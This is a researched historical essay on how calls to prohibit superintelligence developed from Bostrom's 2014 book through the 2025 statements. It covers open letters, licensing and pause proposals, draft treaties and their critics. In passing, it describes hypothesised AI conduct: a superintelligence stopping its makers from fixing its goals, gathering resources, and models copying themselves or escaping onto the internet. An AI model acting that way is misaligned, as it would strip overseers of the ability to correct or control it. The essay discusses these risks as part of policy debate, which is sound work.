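# How calls to ban superintelligence moved from the fringe to mainstream statements, 2014–2025

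## Research first: the dominant view from 2014 to 2022

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. No superintelligence was known to exist between 2014 and 2025, while researchers, executives and campaigners argued over what to do about the prospect. At the start of that period, almost everyone who feared superintelligence called for research into how to control it, and almost nobody proposed banning it. In October 2025, Nobel laureates, leading AI scientists, former officials and religious leaders signed a public call to prohibit it.

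### The argument and four responses to it

The fear came largely from an argument that had circulated for years before the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals, and almost any level of skill can go with almost any goal. Yet almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to keep itself running, protect the goal from alteration and gather resources. Writing down a harmless goal is also hard. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of the argument, repeats one of Bostrom's examples in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the makers of an ordinary program notice a mistake like that, they can fix it. A superintelligence would have a motive to stop them and would be better than they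 are at achieving its goals, so they would have to get those goals right beforehand. Bostrom called this the control problem, and he thought that failing to solve it could plausibly end in human extinction.

People who accepted some version of this argument drew different conclusions from it. Four positions recur.

| Position | What it forbids | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Research first | Nothing; its supporters want more work on safety | Not applicable |
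| Licensing | Building or releasing powerful AI without a public authority's permission | As long as the law stands, though developers who meet the conditions may go ahead |
| Pause | Training the most powerful systems | A stated period, such as six months |
| Prohibition | Developing superintelligence | Permanently, or until stated conditions hold |

These policies can overlap in practice. A licensing authority that never found an applicant safe enough would in effect impose a ban. A pause ends on a set date, whatever researchers have learned by then, whereas the conditional prohibition that signatories called for in October 2025 would end only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. In the older literature, deliberately giving up research on a dangerous technology is usually called relinquishment.

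### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom recommended measures well short of a ban. He wanted more effort on the control problem, and told The Register (2015) that extra money for it "would be well spent". He also proposed differential technological development, meaning that society should slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of extinction, and speed up those that protect against such risks. Under his "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals.

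The policy researcher Miles Brundage found little to disagree with in either principle, but also little to act on. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, his review of the book, he noted that Bostrom gave few hints about which technologies to slow or how. Bostrom did not reach any strong conclusion about one candidate, the emulation of whole human brains in software.

Perhaps for that reason, readers disagreed about how much delay Bostrom wanted. Agar thought he was urging humanity to put off human-level AI until someone had solved the control problem. Brundage thought the main lesson was that control is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if highly intelligent systems are decades away. The principle of slowing dangerous technologies supports Agar's reading. Brundage's reading fits better with Bostrom's actions in the months after publication, when he asked for research money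 and signed a letter asking for research. Some researchers doubted that AI would become so capable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, suspected in 2015 that it might hit a wall of complexity first.

Agar argued against delay because he expected the solution to the control problem to come from progress in AI, so delay would only postpone it. He compared the problem to building the car batteries of ten years' time, which engineers do not yet know how to do but can reasonably expect to achieve by continuing their current work. He also argued that machines would gain the ability to act in the world gradually, which would give humans ample protection. IBM's Watson, for example, had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not plan a trip to the cities it named.

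Agar also wrote that if a superintelligence would defeat every safeguard as easily as Bostrom suggested, delay would not be enough, and abandoning AI altogether would seem to be the only effective response. He meant this as a sign that Bostrom had exaggerated the problem. Later advocates of prohibition accepted much of Bostrom's premise and reached a conclusion close to the one Agar thought absurd.

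### Where a ban stood in 2014

The best guide to how specialists viewed a ban at the time is Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the whole field that first appeared online in December 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted society's possible responses into five groups: do nothing, integrate AGIs into human institutions, regulate research, enhance human abilities so that people keep up, or relinquish the technology. The proposals they thought most promising included regulation, merging humans with machines, and several technical ideas for confining AGI or designing it to be safe, but not relinquishment.

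Proposals to stop or restrict the technology already had advocates. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested that at least some AGI research might have to stop, along with some work in genetics and nanotechnology. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though he later said he no longer believed this could work. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that advanced chips come from a small number of expensive factories, which regulators could easily target. Weng and colleagues considered a ban on AGI that might be permanent or might last until society had found a way to settle conflicts between human and robot values. The temporary version is close, at least in form, to the 2025 statement.

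The environmental writer Bill McKibben offered historical precedents for giving up a technology: China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoned DDT, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan went on to fight in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and American farmers widely grow modified crops. DDT and CFCs, they added, had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries and that no clear line would divide safe AGI research from dangerous research. They concluded that nobody had ever permanently relinquished a general, multi-use technology, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect it in future. They did not regard relinquishment as "a viable class of proposals".

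Some milder schemes still included prohibition, as a power that an authority could use case by case. Yampolskiy himself had proposed review boards like those that oversee medical research, with restrictions ranging from supervision to a complete ban. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to examine dangerous projects, and a law forbidding any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson's proposal for an international treaty was possibly the most detailed of the time. It would have required states to regulate a line of research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about it.

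Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation because they thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible scenarios. But they judged regulation unlikely in the near future, since mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. They cited a prediction by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that would make the possibility of AGI evident to the public and policymakers, as the Soviet satellite did for space in 1957. Goertzel and Pitt added that human-level AI might follow soon afterward, while a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate.

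### What the collective texts asked for

Research was attractive because bans seemed unworkable and regulation remote. It could begin without a treaty, and people who disagreed about the danger could support it together. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured starting early because nobody knew how much work safe AGI would take or which disciplines it would require. They also agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on the problem, that early study might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe before anyone had invested heavily in them.

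The first large open letter on the subject was the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and wrote that such systems "must do what we want them to do". They didn't ask anyone to stop or delay anything, and the letter doesn't contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

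According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the first 70 or so signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, three of the most influential machine learning researchers. Brundage records that Elon Musk gave $10 million for this kind of research, of which $1.5 million was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom. Because the letter's request was so modest, the signatures mostly show how wide a group would agree to research, and they are poor evidence of what anyone thought about a ban.

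Two years later the institute brought researchers together at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced 23 principles, which CSER (2017) called a major outcome. They were more cautious than the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and called for "strict safety and control measures" for any AI system designed to improve or copy itself rapidly. The last principle, a slightly altered version of Bostrom's common good principle, says that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

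That wording limits the purpose of superintelligence but implicitly allows someone to build it. The 23 principles include no body to check the purpose and no point at which work must stop, so the head of a company trying to build AGI could sign them without changing plans. GeekWire reported more than 800 supporters, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

### Why slowing down stayed off the table

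By 2022 outsiders had begun to find this arrangement odd. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the question he heard most often about AI safety was why the movement did not oppose AI companies the way environmentalists oppose oil companies. He mostly defended the existing alliance. He argued that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to firms that cared less about safety, or to China. Safety researchers would also risk losing their access to the latest models and their reputation among AI researchers. But he conceded that a deal with China might be no harder than technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

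*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from the small research group AI Impacts, gave a deeper explanation. It argued that safety researchers and lab researchers both wanted a technological utopia, with AGI as the main tool for reaching it, and differed mainly over how hard AGI would be to align. If that is right, a ban was unattractive to many of the people most afraid of AI because it threatened a future they hoped for.

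That December, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had signed the 2015 letter, wrote in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that among people worried about extinction, proposals for actively slowing AI had "historically been dismissed and ignored". She said that she could speak only for her corner of a large community, and that some related ideas, such as differential development, did get serious attention. Still, her account agrees with that of Alexander, who was arguing the other side.

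One reason people gave Grace was the arms race, in which careless developers win if careful ones slow down. She answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so both do best to build. But if any building at all brings a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything, building alone yields an expected loss of one unit, compared with zero if both hold back, and each player does best by copying the other. The same payoffs imply that building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and never the better choice if it is above 90 per cent.

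Grace admitted that the numbers were made up. The game does show that whether there is a race depends on how dangerous the players believe AI to be. This is also its weakness as a reply, because a government or company that puts the risk at a few per cent will still see a race. Grace partly answered this with a more elaborate model, in which a player still did best to put everything into safety when the chance of doom from unaligned AGI was only 7 per cent. That result assumed that half the benefit of the safety work would reach the rival.

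Others told Grace that coordination on the necessary scale was hopeless. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that if the leading developers refrained from building AGI, weaker ones would build it a couple of years later, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Grace thought people were picturing a world government, when much looser arrangements often suffice. Many countries have refrained from cloning or genetically modifying people, as far as she knew without explicit coordination, and geneticists once organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. She also saw a double standard in people who had spent years on technical alignment, an enormously ambitious project, but dismissed the political task after little thought.

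Grace's examples do not fully answer Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection, since cloning is a narrow technology and AGI is a general one. But they had doubted that anyone could give up such a technology permanently, and Grace was asking for less. She argued that even a year or two of delay would leave time for safety research and for shifts in geopolitics and public opinion.

Many people in AI safety also feared that calling for slower progress would look like a betrayal of their friends in the labs. The researcher Steven Byrnes expected AI researchers to start seeing them as enemies and Luddites. Grace replied that caution was in the researchers' interest too, because the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. Possible retaliation by the labs was a risk to weigh, but it did not make caution a betrayal. The worry applied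 only to the safety community, since people outside it could campaign for slower AI without betraying friends.

Grace tentatively guessed that some effort to slow AI was a good idea, and she mainly asked people to think about it. She did not call for a ban, but her broad definition of slowing down included halting whole categories of work until researchers could be strongly confident of their safety. For some systems, she noted, that might mean stopping permanently.

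## The case for licensing and for a temporary pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Safety researchers had mostly avoided the subject of slowing AI, but within weeks senators were questioning executives about it under oath. The two main proposals in 2023 were licensing and a temporary pause.

### From regulation to licences

Sam Altman, the best-known advocate of licensing in 2023, had been asking for regulation since 2015, when he ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His next post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed a new US agency to look out for groups training such a system. Companies would show regulators their current capabilities from time to time, without having to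 reveal their methods. Past some checkpoint, the rules might confine development to computers with no network connection, or require a human to approve each round of a program's self-improvement. Altman doubted that this would prevent anything except accidents, but thought it worth trying. He did not suggest that companies should need permission to begin development.

On 16 May 2023 Altman, by then chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. His written text, Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was a little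 softer because it refers to "licensing or registration requirements", and registration can mean only telling the authority what you are doing.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold for a licence was by the computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, individual researchers and open-source projects would stay below it. Products then on sale would too, since Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023.

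Several senators liked the idea of licensing AI. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help to commit election fraud, so a rule about uses would be hard to apply.

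Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need an international regulator for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year.

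OpenAI's founders gave two reasons for not simply banning superintelligence: they expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought that stopping it would be risky and hard. They argued that because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is rising, a ban would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. This second reason also counts against their own proposal, because an agency that licenses every project above a threshold must find the projects that have not applied, which is most of what enforcing a ban would require. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this much easier. If so, it would also help to enforce a ban, at least until superintelligence became cheap enough to build undetected. The expected benefits are therefore the stronger of their two reasons for preferring licences.

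In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) says that an independent oversight body would register companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and could audit applicants. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) adds that registration would also cover models for high-risk situations. The scheme was broader than Altman's. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, welcomed licences for models "like GPT-4", which was already on the market. The framework did not become law, but in 2025 the two senators introduced a bill on safety evaluations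 for advanced AI.

### What the pause letter asked for

The call for a pause had come first. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had asked only for research. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

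Labs and independent experts were supposed to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Outsiders would audit the protocols, which were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, certify systems and settle who is liable for harm. A licensing agency would need most of those things, so supporters of licensing and supporters of a pause disagreed less than their arguments in 2023 suggested.

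The best argument for the pause was about competition. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute guessed that the labs would like to slow down but feared losing ground to one another. A public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. The institute also cited the geneticists' moratorium that Grace had mentioned. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in 1975 to decide which ones were too dangerous, and then resumed the rest under rules.

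Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Mila, the Quebec research centre that Bengio founded, confirmed that he signed it, and Murray (2023) names Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the other signatories. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The early list contained false names because the letter leaked before the organisers were ready to check signatures.

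Some signatories did not support the letter's exact terms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, told the senators that he had signed it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to draw attention to the problem, and thought a moratorium should apply to releasing AI to a hundred million people without outside review, rather than to training it. Other signatories later gave similar reasons in interviews.

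The signatories did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. The word appears in the letter only in a footnote, as the title of Bostrom's book. They wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and the institute repeated in its FAQ that research and existing products could continue. One sentence resembles the 2025 statement in saying that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, but the signatories did not ask for a prohibition until then. If every lab had complied, each could have started training a larger model that autumn. Yudkowsky thought the signatories were asking for far too little, and argued in *TIME* for shutting development down.

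### The Statement on AI Risk

Many people who rejected the pause agreed with its supporters about the danger. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading labs.

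The lab leaders could sign the statement because it prescribes no policy, which left it open to people who favoured only research as well as those who wanted a ban. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the Senate that the pause letter had the wrong frame, while Bengio had signed that letter, yet both could support the statement without changing their positions. The signatures therefore show that the heads of the leading labs were now willing to name extinction as a risk in public, which the 2015 letter had not done, but they are not evidence of support for stopping. They also raised the question of why anyone would build a technology that its makers compared to nuclear war, which OpenAI's founders had answered the week before.

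### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from people who also distrusted the AI companies. The letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied within days that the letter fed hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds". They said it also drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and a flood of synthetic media. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and take responsibility for the results.

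The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both kinds of harm and had supported laws against the present ones, including the European Union's AI Act. It told people who thought AGI was hype that AI was growing more powerful whatever one called it, and that nobody knew the upper limit. The two sides overlapped on policy, since the four critics agreed with the letter's request for watermarks on synthetic media, but they differed over what to tell the public. The institute could not fully answer the charge of hype, because describing AI as powerful enough to threaten civilisation also advertises it, though this does not affect whether the description is true.

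Politicians mostly objected that a pause would not happen. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. Booker said that there was no body to enforce a pause and that no one would stop, because "this thing is a race". The institute answered that only a handful of developers could train such models, that the computing power used in training was a good enough measure of a model's strength, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. These answers address foreign rivals and how to define the limit, but not who would make the labs comply. The letter left enforcement to governments, and the senators most interested in AI had just rejected the idea of a pause.

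The pause's six-month length created a further difficulty. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the governance reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and Altman asked the senators what would happen when the time ran out, and whether the labs should then pause for another six. He preferred requiring models to pass tests rather than imposing what he called a "calendar clock pause". Amodei later made a related criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to using the time for technical research, but it has less force against using it to set up regulators, who were also starting from nothing.

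The letter did not lead to a coordinated pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he was describing the company's own schedule and rejected the letter's approach in the same answer.

Critics of licensing suspected that established companies liked the idea because it would keep competitors out. Altman was proposing to license an industry he led, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In May, Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. The framework Hawley backed in September included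 both a licensing body and a right to sue.

Altman answered that the threshold would exempt start-ups and open-source developers. He added that only a few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, and that they deserved "incredible scrutiny". But a start-up that grew into a serious rival would cross the threshold and face the cost of a licence just as it began to compete with OpenAI. Licensing could therefore reduce the danger while also helping the incumbents, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the added safety justified that advantage. Altman himself later opposed approval requirements.

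### Licensing in late 2026

In November 2026, three and a half years after the hearing, Amodei, the head of another lab, was still asking Congress for a law. Altman had thanked Amodei in 2015 for reading drafts of his posts on regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. Amodei also thought a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

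The proposal would serve much of the purpose of licensing without requiring developers to hold a licence. Its central provision, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Government agencies would license some of the outside organisations that test models. Developers could go ahead unless the government stopped them, whereas under Altman's 2023 plan those above the threshold would have needed permission first. The difference might be small in practice, because testing would be mandatory.

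Under Amodei's speed limit, a newer idea, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

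Amodei still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed companies could do so.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that people outside Anthropic received Amodei's proposals coolly. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported the power to block training but thought the plan too weak. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. He wanted AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time to negotiate an international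 slowdown with China.

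## The case for prohibition, from one essay to the 2025 statements

The demand for a halt with no end date reached a mass audience on 29 March 2023, when *TIME* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023). He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed the pause letter, but he did not sign because he thought they were "asking for too little".

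### What Yudkowsky demanded

Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could take at least half as long. Engineers normally learn from a failure and try again, but he expected the first failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone, so the safety work had to come first. If both premises are right, a six-month pause would help little.

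In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. He said he might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop even that exemption if it complicated matters.

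If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted its members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He later said that he meant conventional strikes and had not proposed using nuclear weapons first.

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised Yudkowsky's essay at the White House. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records him quoting the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asking Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery and repeated that the administration had a "comprehensive process" for AI. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that the outlet then asked the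 National Security Council for comment and had received none more than 24 hours later.

Readers who already worried about AI were divided. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter granted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 per cent. Others thought Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear weapons. They pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas bombing a Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power.

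### From an essay to draft rules

Yudkowsky's essay was a list of demands with no plan for getting governments to adopt them. In 2024 the nonprofit ControlAI, founded by Andrea Miotti, published a fuller programme called *A Narrow Path*, which has three phases. Countries would first pass laws to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry, and finally develop a science of intelligence that would let people build transformative AI under human control. The 20 years are an estimate of how long well-executed measures should hold, and *A Narrow Path* proposes no fixed date for lifting the ban.

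ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out the national measures. Governments would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, as well as "precursors" such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running a system, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and they would need a licence for other advanced development. Regulators would rely on these demonstrations and licences to check compliance.

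ControlAI then began briefing lawmakers one by one. In less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians from several parties publicly supported its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That rate is high, but politicians who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than average. The supporters recognised that AI poses an extinction risk and endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but they did not endorse a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote in 2026 that the coalition had grown to more than 125 parliamentarians, again in support of binding regulation. Ministers were cautious. In a written answer of December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously".

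In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's, humanity will die out. The book's website has a sample treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is much more specific than the *TIME* essay, though its drafters call the numbers guesses. Member states would agree not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. To leave a margin for error, they would also ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations in advance, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Smaller runs would need no approval.

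A new International Superintelligence Agency would check compliance mainly by monitoring chips. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. The thresholds are reasonably consistent. At its rated speed, a cluster of exactly 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the forbidden level of computation, but only about a week to reach the level for reporting. A majority of the agency's 15-member council could order an inspection, and no state would have a veto. The treaty's main article sets no end date for the ban, although the preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

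*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, makes the case for a similar treaty without assuming, as the book does, that extinction is nearly certain. Many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and the paper recommends that governments adopt such an agreement even if the risk is "only" that high. This shifts the argument from whether doom is certain to how large a risk would justify such drastic controls.

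### The two statements of 2025

Two much shorter texts that autumn attracted a far wider group, including politicians and celebrities, few of whom would sign a treaty draft with chip thresholds. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September. Three research groups had organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence a month later.

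| Clause | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What to forbid | Unacceptable AI uses and behaviours, which governments would choose | The development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | Governments, through an international agreement | Unspecified |
| By when | The end of 2026 | Unspecified |
| When the prohibition ends | Unspecified | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
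| Enforcement | Robust mechanisms and an independent body | Unspecified |

The organisers of the Red Lines call suggested some possible bans, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, bioweapon design and systems that copy themselves without permission. They left the choice to governments, so people could sign without opposing superintelligence. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. Hinton, Bengio and the writers Stephen Fry and Yuval Noah Harari signed both texts.

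The October signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but left almost all other details open. The prohibition would end only with both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", so neither scientists nor voters could end it alone.

That wording allows people to sign who disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch on 22 October 2025, quotes signatories with very different views. (The release now carries a March 2026 date.) Bengio described what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Fry saw "simply no need" to pursue it, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral. Bengio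 can read the conditions as a route to superintelligence, while Fry and Moore can sign because they expect nobody to meet them for a very long time. Stuart Russell gave the mildest reading, saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction.

As Russell says, the text sets a safety requirement, but it is stricter than he implies. Even a developer who satisfied every regulator would have to wait for the scientific community and the public to agree. Until then, the signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence, which is a prohibition in the ordinary sense.

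### Who signed the October statement

The number of signatories depends on the date. News reports on launch day gave more than 700 or more than 800, and the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 later that day, once the public could sign. The institute's newsletter for that month is titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but the text gives the number as "almost 65,000".

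The launch press release named five people as Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn. Fihn did not win the prize herself, but was executive director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize. The newsletter later counted eight laureates but did not name them.

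The political figures the institute highlighted had all left office. They included the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. Other signatories included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The institute did not name the head of any of those companies, although three of those heads had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

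### The case against a prohibition

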